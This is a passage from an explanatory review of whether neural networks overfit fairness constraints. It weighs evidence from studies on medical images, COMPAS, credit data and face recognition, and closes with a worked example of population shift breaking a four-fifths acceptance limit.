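Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the networks overfit the fairness penalties, but the validation results do not support this well. The validation set holds about 45,000 images that these networks did not train on, and the gaps there were almost as small as in training. The test set has only 234 images. If 15 of about 115 patients of each sex had a given condition, the gap for that condition would have a typical random error of about 0.09. Radiologists also labelled the test images specially, so the difference between the validation and test gaps may partly reflect the labels.

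They also applied the penalties to the validation set and found larger average gaps on the test data than without a penalty. This does not test the two-dataset method, because they used the penalty to adjust all the network's weights to suit the validation set, whereas Cotter and colleagues use that set only to adjust a few multipliers.

Other studies found milder problems. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) trained a network with 201 hidden units on COMPAS. Under an equal-opportunity constraint, the groups' true positive rates matched in training, and the gap between them also shrank substantially on test data. *Equal Improvability* (2022) compares groups by how many rejected people could gain acceptance with limited effort. On a German credit dataset, its methods left disparities of about 0.02 in training and 0.05 on test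 data, which the paper does not treat as overfitting.

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) measured the difference between training and test fairness on COMPAS for training samples of various sizes. It concludes that neural networks overfit fairness, to a degree that depends on the data and the algorithm.

### People from a different population

Cherepanova and colleagues trained a face recognition network to separate women's faces from one another more strongly, because it recognized women less accurately than men. On new photographs of people from the training data, the accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On photographs of people the network had never seen, it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, the clearest failure in the study. This method changes the training loss and does not use a surrogate for a counted gap, but a fairness constraint could fail in the same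 way if the validation set contains the same people as the training set.

Population shift can also cause a classifier to violate a limit that it once met exactly. Suppose the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, so the classifier accepts 30.9% of each group. If the mean among later applicants from group A falls to −0.8, the classifier will accept 21.2% of them. The gap between the groups' acceptance rates is then 0.097 and the ratio is 0.69, below four-fifths. A developer could not have detected this with a larger sample of the original applicants, and so has to keep counting decisions after the classifier is in use.
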